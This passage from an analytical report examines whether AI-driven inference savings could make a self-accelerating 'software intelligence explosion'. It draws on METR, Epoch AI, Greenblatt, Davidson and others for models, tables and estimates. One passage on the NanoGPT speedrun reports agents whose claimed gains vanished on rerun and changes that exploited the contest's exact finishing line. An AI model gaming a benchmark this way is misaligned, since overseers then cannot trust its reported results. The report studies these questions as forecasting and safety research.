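However, prices seem to be nearing a floor at the bottom of the range. The price of matching GPT-3 on a general-knowledge exam fell from 60 dollars in November 2021 to 56 cents in July 2023, or about 17-fold a year. Between December 2023 and October 2024 it fell from 20 cents to 7, or only about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that below a certain number of weights, a model probably can't be a good general agent, however well its developer distils a larger one into it. It also warns that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their scores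 may overstate how much of the larger model's ability they keep.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has used the human brain to estimate how far such gains could go. He assumes that a brain does about 10¹⁴ operations a second. An H100 chip does roughly ten times as many, so if it costs 2 dollars an hour, it could run ten human-level systems for 20 cents an hour each. Greenblatt thinks AI systems could be much more efficient than the brain at engineering work, because biology limits the brain's wiring and memory, much of its capacity goes to the senses, and AI systems can learn from far more than a lifetime's experience. He guesses that an AI system could be between 100 and 10 million times as efficient as a brain at tasks such as coding. He uses 10,000 for illustration, which would put 100,000 human equivalents on one chip. He concludes that the limits of efficiency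 are too far off to be an obstacle.

If the 30,000-dollar question in the thought experiment would take an expert a month, or 160 hours, a system as efficient as the brain could answer it for 32 dollars. The cost could fall about 940-fold, before counting any of Greenblatt's gains over the brain.

The estimate's arithmetic is solid, but its inputs are much less so. Others put the brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would leave one human equivalent per chip instead of ten. The range for how far AI systems could surpass the brain's efficiency covers five powers of ten, and no measurement supports the 10,000 in the middle. Greenblatt counts arithmetic, although memory access usually limits how fast a chip generates text. The estimate also leaves out how much research it would take to find such an efficient system. It is decent evidence that AI systems in general won't run out of room for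 savings soon but, like the earlier comparison with the brain, almost no evidence about weights that a laboratory already has.

### Picking the low apples

Even if there is a lot of headroom, an AI system may be able to reach only part of it. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In April 2026 Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compared an algorithm to a tree whose apples are the improvements still to be found. People can reach every apple, slowly. AI agents pick faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height. Their equation is

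apples remaining = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1 per million dollars, these are the shares of apples left on the tree:

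| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 68% | 90% | 68% |
| $5 million | 50% | 61% | 42% |
| $10 million | 50% | 37% | 25% |
| $20 million | 50% | 14% | 9% |

Agents do much better at first, but people overtake them at about 7 million dollars of spending, because the agents have run out of apples they can reach. The best plan is to spend on agents until an extra dollar would find as many apples if spent on people, then switch to people. In this example the switch comes after 2.2 million dollars, which buys as much progress as 5.9 million spent on people. After that, people find the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without the agents, so the agents provide a one-time jump in progress.

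The model explains why an agent that does a week of human work for a small fee can't do two weeks of work for twice the fee. It also predicts that progress will jump with each more capable generation of AI models. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, since new AI models come out often and each human discovery may open up new work for agents. They very roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-optimized problem.

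Their evidence comes mostly from algorithms that people had already tuned. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by roughly 11 percent. Karpathy said he had missed all of them but that none was groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, Muon, a new optimizer invented by people, cut the time by 21 percent. Two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent by speeding up loops and combining operations.

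The model ranks improvements on a single scale of difficulty and assumes people can find all of them, which doesn't fit later results well. W12 apparently worked where experts' earlier lossless formats had failed, and the Fourier transform algorithms improved on a bound that people had failed to beat for sixty years. AI systems can evidently find some improvements that people can't, at least where a computer can check the answer with little computation. The jumps could then be much larger than the early examples suggest, but each would still end when the agents ran out of improvements they could find.

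### How much is an agent's work worth?

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to measure how long such a jump lasts, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent makes as much progress on a problem as a person would with the same money. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. To find the horizon, researchers run an agent with a large budget, record its best result at each level of spending, and see where the curve of those results crosses the human one. Spending includes the agent's tokens and the computing for its experiments.

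METR tried this on the same training contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes. METR first estimated how much work this progress took people. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together cut training time by 9.8 percent. METR also had a language model judge the difficulty of other contributions, and it used both sources to estimate that each further 1 percent took about 16 hours of work, or 2,500 dollars.

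Six models then worked alone on the March 2026 version, each with 32 chips and up to $10,000 over five days. METR reran every solution reported as an improvement, because run times vary and an agent that keeps its best scores will tend to keep lucky runs. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. The other four models had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent.

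The result depends heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Assumed cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, and rejected some changes because they exploited the exact finishing line. However, METR thinks its setup was inefficient. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, probably because the agents always had all 32 chips available. METR does not expect a cheaper setup to raise the final gain much, because the curves had flattened.

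Human contestants' progress in the same contest did not flatten in the same way. Early on, when they were mostly importing published techniques, each 1 percent improvement cost about 200 dollars. The cost then rose to about 2,500 dollars and stayed roughly constant while the training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range, but the record suggests that a field can still have a lot of progress left after its gains become expensive.

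Both agents are now several months behind the strongest models. The contest also measures training speed rather than inference speed, and METR tested the agents without human help. The $3,300 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a current model could reduce inference costs, but the same method would work well for inference. A laboratory could have its newest model work on the laboratory's own serving software, record the gains at each level of spending, and see whether the horizon grows from one model to the next.

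### The falling price of a fixed ability

The longest record of savings comes from prices. For six benchmarks, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match an earlier model's score. The price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell 40-fold per year, and the other rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. Epoch AI later cautioned against relying on this series because it ignores the extra tokens that reasoning models use and because developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks.

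Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues instead measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. They estimated how fast the price fell at a given score, counting only models that improved on earlier ones in price or accuracy. Prices fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on contest mathematics. On a software engineering benchmark the estimate was also about 5-fold, but with only 13 data points, the range was from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall. Epoch AI's February 2026 estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year is similar.

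At that rate, the 30,000-dollar question would cost between 300 and 1,200 dollars after two years, even if the laboratory made no special effort to reduce the cost. The cost might fall faster at first, since Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. But the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers keep using larger models and longer reasoning to reach the best score.

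Prices are falling for several reasons, and only some of them involve getting more work out of a given chip. Gundlach and colleagues separated out the effects of better chips and thinner profit margins. For better chips, they used an earlier estimate that the cost of a given level of chip performance falls 30 percent a year. For thinner margins, they compared all models with open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can offer them.

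| Yearly fall in price | Science questions | Contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Better chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Everything else | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Multiplying the effects of the three causes gives the total. Newer data on chips hardly changes the split among them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, which would leave a factor of about 3.1 for everything else on both tests.

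The remaining threefold gain is uncertain. For science questions, its 90 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, even those that did not improve on earlier ones, the price on science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than chips alone would explain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined the threefold figure with three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient, which were 2.7-fold, 2.5-fold and only 1.1-fold a year. The pooled estimate was 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

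"Everything else" also ranges from faster kernels and speculative decoding to distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. Some of the savings come from training a smaller model for longer, so that it matches a larger one. Greenblatt points out that this moves computing from inference to training and is not purely an improvement in algorithms. Developers have been able to do this because the computing they use to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to give up something else to do the same.

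The low estimate that Tadepalli cites, from a separate study led by Gundlach, raises a related doubt. The study retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. By its count, training became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that depend on the scale of the training run. The remaining factor of 2.6, or about 9 percent a year, was independent of scale. If efficiency at running models behaves the same way, a loop without new chips would progress much more slowly than the historical trend.

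### Savings from before AI did the searching

Almost all of this decline happened before AI systems played a known part in it. Epoch AI's price series ends in February 2025, three months before Google announced AlphaEvolve. Gundlach and colleagues' data ends in November 2025, five months before OpenAI first reported that Codex had made its servers faster. Google was using AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula during that time, but its 0.7 percent gain is negligible next to a threefold one. Engineers surely used AI coding assistants during these years, but nobody has measured how much the assistants helped.

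The lowest and highest readings of the two savings that OpenAI credited to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 are a 1.25-fold gain and a 1.44-fold gain. At the older trend of threefold a year, software and training improvements deliver gains of that size in about two and a half months and four months. The comparison slightly understates GPT-5.6 Sol's contribution, because the trend includes gains from training better and smaller models, while GPT-5.6 Sol was speeding up an existing one. To show that AI-driven searches have raised the rate, a company would need to keep cutting the cost of a fixed ability by clearly more than threefold a year, after allowing for new chips and lower margins.

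## When one saving speeds up the next

The fifth assumption in the thought experiment requires costs to fall at a rising rate, and a threefold drop every year is a constant rate. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but the rate rises only if their extra work outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further savings.

### The efficiency-only loop as an equation

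Let A be inference efficiency, and let K be a fixed stock of chips that a laboratory uses to run AI researchers. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers, so the amount of research labour is K × A. Suppose these researchers do all the work and never become more capable, only cheaper. Improvements then arrive at the rate

increase in A per month = θ × (KA)^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace of progress. The exponent λ, unrelated to the λ in the apple-picking model, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, doubling a system's efficiency doubles the research needed for its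 next 1 percent gain. If λ is still 1 but β is 2, the research needed quadruples.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which has to rise if progress is to accelerate:

growth rate of A = θ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation of this kind in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Since θ and K stay fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, called the return to research, is the percentage by which efficiency rises when cumulative research effort rises by 1 percent.

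If a laboratory cuts its inference cost by 20 percent, as OpenAI reported doing in July 2026, the same chips can do 1.25 times as much research. With λ = 1, the new growth rate is 1.25^(1−β) times the old one, so growth speeds up if β is below 1, stays the same if β is 1, and slows down if β is above 1. In the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in every case.

| | β = 2, r = 0.5 | β = 1, r = 1 | β = 0.5, r = 2 |
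|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after the 20 percent cut | 20% lower | unchanged | 12% higher |
| Second doubling takes | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling takes | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling takes | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Time to become 16 times as efficient | 15 years | 4 years | 2.6 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the last column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. No real system can do that, because r has to fall as the headroom runs out. To account for this, Davidson and Houlden (2025) lower r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

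The searches in the earlier break-even example fit the same pattern. When each 1 percent saving took 2 percent more computing than the last, r was about 0.5 and progress slowed. When each saving took only half a percent more, r was about 2.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with an imaginary lab that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Savings get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings get faster only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the number of researchers doubles.

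A loop that slows down can still produce large gains. In the first column of the table, the loop makes inference 8 times as efficient after seven years. A laboratory that doesn't reinvest its savings, and whose research labour therefore never grows, reaches only 3.9 times in the same period.

### When research also needs experiments

So far the equation has counted only thinking. Researchers also need experimental compute, meaning chips for testing their ideas, and Epoch AI warns that leaving it out overstates the case for acceleration. A common way to include it is to let labour account for a share α of research effort:

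research effort = labour^α × experimental compute^(1−α)

If experimental compute is fixed, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 2^α. The exponent in the growth rate becomes αλ − β, so the loop accelerates only if αr > 1. Davidson and Houlden assume α is 0.5, so r would have to exceed 2. With an r of 1.5, a loop that would have accelerated if research effort depended only on labour slows down instead, and with λ = 1 each doubling takes about 12 percent longer than the last. The formula also assumes extra thinking can always make up for some missing experiments, which may not be true.

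The condition eases if experiments get cheaper too. Suppose that every 1 percent gain in inference efficiency also stretches the experimental chips by φ percent. The condition is then

r × (α + (1 − α) × φ) > 1

With φ = 1 it goes back to r > 1. With φ = 0 it is αr > 1 again.

The value of φ probably depends on the kind of saving. Testing a faster kernel or a new way of batching mostly involves running the model, so a faster model makes the tests cheaper almost in proportion. Testing a new architecture involves training a model, which a faster inference kernel does little to speed up. A loop that only speeds up existing models might have a φ near 1, but its gains have a calculable limit. The search for new architectures has far more room for improvement but a much lower φ.

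### More chips and slower releases

K appears in the growth rate but not in r. If λ is 1 and a laboratory doubles the chips that run its researchers, progress becomes twice as fast in all three columns of the table, but the slowing loop still slows. A company could therefore report rapid savings after moving many chips into research, even though its loop is no closer to sustaining itself.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion in a more general model and adds two results that bear on the fourth assumption, that engineers can put improvements to use quickly. The model has a reproduction number, much like the k of a nuclear reactor:

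reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement raises later research productivity, σ is how quickly research gets harder, and χ is the fraction of the gain that survives testing, integration and release. In the efficiency-only loop, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so the reproduction number equals r if none of the gain is lost. If a fifth of the gain is lost, r has to exceed 1.25 for the reproduction number to exceed 1. Some loss is likely, because draft models and kernels need redoing for each new model or chip.

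The other result is that delay limits how fast a lead can grow. Suppose one extra improvement puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would have been. In a self-amplifying loop that lead grows, but its growth rate can't exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay, however many researchers the laboratory runs. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead doubles every ten months at best. If software changes go live within a month, it could double in under two months. Burtsev also finds that a loop just past the threshold amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. A chart of falling costs therefore can't show which side of the threshold a laboratory is on. Finding out requires measuring r.

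### Estimates of the return to research

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates for some time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson use this method to estimate r for computer algorithms in general. The median algorithm in one survey improved by 28 percent a year on very large problems, and employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution. The other estimates in the table are Epoch AI's.

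| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program Stockfish | Computing time for a given strength of play | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Running time | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computing used in training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data used in training | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Running time | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Computing for very large problems | about 4 |

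The chess figure is based on the best data. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves the program's rating, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced them. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The standard error is 0.15, so the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error from 1. For each of the next four fields in the table, Epoch AI had a single average growth rate and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. With so little data, the ranges are wide, and the one for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

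Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), also estimate r for language models, vision and reinforcement learning. Their ranges for all three include 1, and they consider the data on both effort and results very imperfect. For comparison, Epoch AI puts r for the American economy at about 0.25. Software research clearly has higher returns than research in general, but that doesn't show that its r is above 1.

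None of the table's rows measures the cost of running a language model. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the vision figure, which is about training. They argue that it is still a fair guide because an OpenAI study of image recognition found that the computing needed to run a model halved every 15 months, and the computing needed to train one halved every 16.

All of these fields also had growing supplies of computing power. Eth and Davidson raise their figures by up to a factor of two for methods such as fine-tuning, and by up to another factor of two because better models do better research. That gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stops growing. The lower range already allows for fixed experimental compute, so it corresponds to αr and shouldn't be multiplied by α again. The allowance for better models doesn't apply to a loop that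 only improves efficiency, and removing it lowers the top of the range from 2 to about 1.

### Estimates for a loop that only cuts costs

Davidson has also estimated r for cheaper inference alone. Ryan Greenblatt, who made the brain-based estimate of headroom, cites three of Davidson's estimates: about 1, 1.5 and 1.6. Davidson gave even odds that a loop driven only by efficiency gains would accelerate, at least for a while.

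At these values, the need for experiments can easily stop the loop from accelerating. At 1, the loop never accelerates. At 1.6, with experimental compute fixed, labour must account for more than 62 percent of research effort for the loop to accelerate. If its share is only half, the compute needed per experiment must fall by at least a quarter of a percent for every 1 percent gain in inference efficiency.

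Davidson and Houlden later estimated r for all software progress, including gains in capability. They started from the vision figure and adjusted it step by step. Their r already includes α, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. The last column of the table repeats their steps except the adjustment for more capable models.

| Step | Davidson and Houlden | Without capability gains |
|---|---|---|
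| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models smarter | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods | 4 | 2.0 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 | 1.5 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger systems | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The estimate of r is therefore a little above 1 with the capability step and about 0.6 without it. But Davidson and Houlden's range runs from a third of their estimate to three times it. The same range around 0.6 would reach 1.8, so r could be above 1 even without the capability step.

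Even in their central case, progress barely accelerates at first. How quickly the doubling time changes depends on λ × α as well as on r, and they put that product at 0.3. Each doubling then takes 3 percent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 15 percent more if r is 0.6.

They say they know of no good evidence for λ. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader objected that half the inputs to one of the main estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That seems fair, and it applies at least as much to the column without capability gains.

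### How much labour a cheaper token buys

The basic loop counts 25 percent more researchers as 25 percent more labour. Greenblatt thinks they are worth a bit less, since ten people who work at the same time usually achieve less than one person who works ten times as fast. His rule is

gain in labour = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (gain in speed)^0.3

Suppose a laboratory halves its cost by moving to a model with half as many weights. The lower cost is equivalent to multiplying its labour by 2^0.7, or 1.62. A smaller model also answers faster, and Greenblatt estimates this speedup at roughly the cube root of the cost reduction, or 1.26 times. Raising the speedup to the power 0.3 gives a further factor of 1.07. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.74 times the labour, or 2^0.8.

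If the exponent λ is 0.8 instead of 1, a 20 percent cost cut gives 20 percent more effective labour instead of 25 percent. The loop with β = 1, which grew at a constant rate when λ was 1, now slows by about 4 percent after the cut. The loop with β = 0.5 still accelerates, but by 7 percent instead of 12. Estimates of r from past data already include the loss from people working in parallel, so applying the exponent to them would count that loss twice.

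Greenblatt's 0.8 is for smaller models, and other ways of halving the cost would give different exponents:

- A kernel that makes every step twice as fast lets the same number of researchers work at twice the speed, so labour doubles.
- A larger batch that halves the cost but also halves each researcher's speed gives only 1.3 times the labour.

Two laboratories could announce the same saving and get quite different amounts of research out of it.

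Greenblatt also tries to link the cost of running a model to training efficiency, where most of the data are. He guesses that cutting the cost of an existing ability is somewhat easier than making training more efficient, so that a twofold gain in training would be about as hard as a 2.38-fold (2^1.25) cut in running costs. The vision figure of 1.4 for training would then become 1.75 for inference. However, he considers any exponent from 0.5 to 2 plausible, which gives results from 0.7 to 2.8.

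### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues make the most recent attempt to put numbers into a condition of this kind. Theirs has three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth in algorithmic efficiency by the growth in research effort. Both are about threefold a year, so the result is 1.

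Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Judging from past models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling training efficiency does the same.

Nobody has measured the middle factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each doubling of efficiency brings 4.5 points and has to double research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

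The observed figure is lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time had found no clear gain from AI on engineering tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, while 15 percent per point would have given more than a ninefold gain. Acceleration requires the product of the three factors to be more than 1, and with the observed figure it is about 0.56.

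Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Even an accurate figure for engineering would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research needs more than labour. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 could therefore understate the effect of the newest models.

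The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ widely. The table keeps the growth in research effort at threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
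| 3.5-fold (all methods, lower estimate) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods, higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is rising much faster than before, the return to research is lower than the table suggests and the threshold is higher.

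### What nobody has measured about the cost loop

In the loop that Cunningham and colleagues calibrate, better algorithms make a smarter model, which then does better research. In the efficiency-only loop, the model stays the same, but cheaper inference lets the laboratory run more copies of it, so neither the 15 percent nor the 9 percent figure directly shows whether this loop would sustain itself.

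Their framework does show what a laboratory would have to measure. They reason that if it divides its research budget sensibly among staff, experiments and AI labour, the effect of having more AI labour equals that labour's share of the budget. For the cost loop, the condition is then

return to research on inference efficiency × AI labour's share of research spending > 1

This is again the condition αr > 1, where α is AI labour's share of the budget, a figure a company could find in its accounts. If that share is a tenth, a 20 percent cost cut adds only about 2 percent to research effort, and r would have to exceed 10. If the share is half, r has to exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share at any company. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows only that its coding agents used at most 1 percent of research compute at the start of those six months, because a larger starting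 share would now exceed 100 percent.

There is also no direct measurement of the return to research on inference efficiency. The closest substitute is the fall in prices measured by Gundlach and colleagues, about threefold a year after removing the effects of better chips and thinner margins. Dividing by a threefold growth in research effort gives an r of about 1, though uncertainty in the price data alone puts r anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7. Part of the price fall also came from training smaller models for longer, and the growth in effort covers all AI research, not just work on inference. A company could estimate r much better from a record of one fixed model's running cost and the effort spent on lowering it, which would also test OpenAI's forecast.

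For example, in SpecPilot's results on one H100, the second and third rounds together gained about as much as the first but took twice the chip time. If λ is 1, β is about 1.9 and r is about 0.5. If we count code changes instead of chip time, r is about 0.3, since the later rounds had four times as many. Both values of r are for one model on one chip, where performance was near its ceiling and returns should fall quickly. They also leave out the tokens that the agents used.

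## Limits from experiments, hardware, people and spending

SpecPilot's agents could measure the speed of most of their ideas on a single chip within hours. A laboratory that wants to cut the cost of its largest model also needs chips for bigger experiments, time for training runs, engineers who can deploy changes, and money. If any of these runs short, adding more AI agents achieves little, however cheap they are.

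### When more thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, a cost-conscious company raises its computing per employee by σ percent. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, like oil and gas in a power plant that can burn either, and complements when σ is below 1, like trucks and drivers.

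Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on researchers and experimental compute. The table shows how much total research effort grows when cheaper inference multiplies the number of AI researchers but experimental compute stays the same.

| Number of researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
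| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 2 |

The three columns look much the same after the first doubling but differ enormously after a hundredfold increase, so a laboratory can learn little from its early experience with AI researchers about which column it is in.

The condition αr > 1, which the last section used for a laboratory with fixed experimental compute, applies to the middle column. With σ above 1, the loop eventually needs only r > 1. With σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises. Even a fixed team of people would then make accelerating progress, which almost never happens in practice. The ceiling can still be high. At σ = 0.8, it is 16 times the starting effort instead of 2, which leaves room for several good doublings.

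Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They gathered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They looked at how the companies' ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

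The first model measures compute in arithmetic operations. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more compute that it took up a growing share of their research budgets. If compute and staff were complements, that share would not have grown, because companies would have needed the money for staff to make use of the extra compute. The model's estimate of σ is 2.58.

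The second model counts experiments near the size of the companies' largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies were therefore spending a growing share on experiments whose price was rising faster than wages, as buyers do with a complement. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments.

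So the same data can put a laboratory either to the left of the table's first column or to the right of its last. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that nine times as much of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments as to final training runs that year. The two sources probably count differently, but a constant ratio is hard to believe when estimates for a single year are that far apart.

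The assumption weakens the second model more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and the estimate depends entirely on how headcounts moved. PitchBook's headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers, so the figure of −0.10 deserves little weight. Still, the second model does expose a problem with the first. If plain operations were the right measure, adding the size of the training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so reversed it.

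OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports a survey that asked the company's research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount, so the two losses seemed about equally bad. If σ is 1, compute then has about 59 percent of the combined weight of the two and people have 41 percent, not far from the even split that Davidson and Houlden assumed. Only 101 people answered, and the choice was hypothetical, but their answers may be more informative than the wage data because they do the work themselves.

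### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research use the same chips that experiments need. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading model, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the cost of having one engineer manage 50 copies of a model, each working a quarter of the time and otherwise waiting for results. The tokens would cost about $400,000 a year, roughly an engineer's salary.

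A critic replied that if the laboratory spent as much on experiments as on the copies, each copy would have 8,000 dollars a year, enough to rent about one H100 while it waited. The critic doubted that many unreliable researchers with one chip each would beat a few excellent ones who could use tens of thousands of chips for months. Greenblatt answered that a laboratory would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on AI researchers. He added that people already use far more compute than such agents would. At 2 dollars an hour per chip, a researcher who keeps 2,000 chips busy all year uses 35 million dollars of computing, so 400,000 dollars' worth of agents would add about 1 percent to that.

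A loop that improves only efficiency keeps adding AI researchers, which leaves fewer chips for each one's experiments. For example, a laboratory might use 200 chips to run AI researchers and 800 to run experiments. If each researcher needs one chip, there are 200 researchers with four experimental chips each. If inference becomes eight times as efficient, the same 200 chips can run 1,600 researchers, each with half a chip for experiments.

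Greenblatt replies that experiments that consist of running a model need less compute as the model becomes more efficient, which is the φ near 1 case from the last section. The 1,600 researchers can then run eight times as many such tests on the same 800 chips. If they are training new models from scratch, where φ is low, they have to share the same number of experiments that 200 researchers had before. Greenblatt accepts that these training runs would have to become ever smaller relative to the largest models. He considers this a real problem, but thinks the loop could make many more tenfold gains before this stopped it.

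His reply also weakens the case for applying Whitfill and Wu's second model to this loop. Large experiments became expensive between 2014 and 2024 because companies kept building larger AI models. In an efficiency-only loop the AI model's ability stays fixed, so a test of its serving software does not grow. The second model still applies to the search for new architectures. A laboratory could relieve the shortage there if its AI researchers learned to predict the results of large runs from small ones better than people can. If a run a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full result, the laboratory can do a thousand times as many runs with the same computing power.

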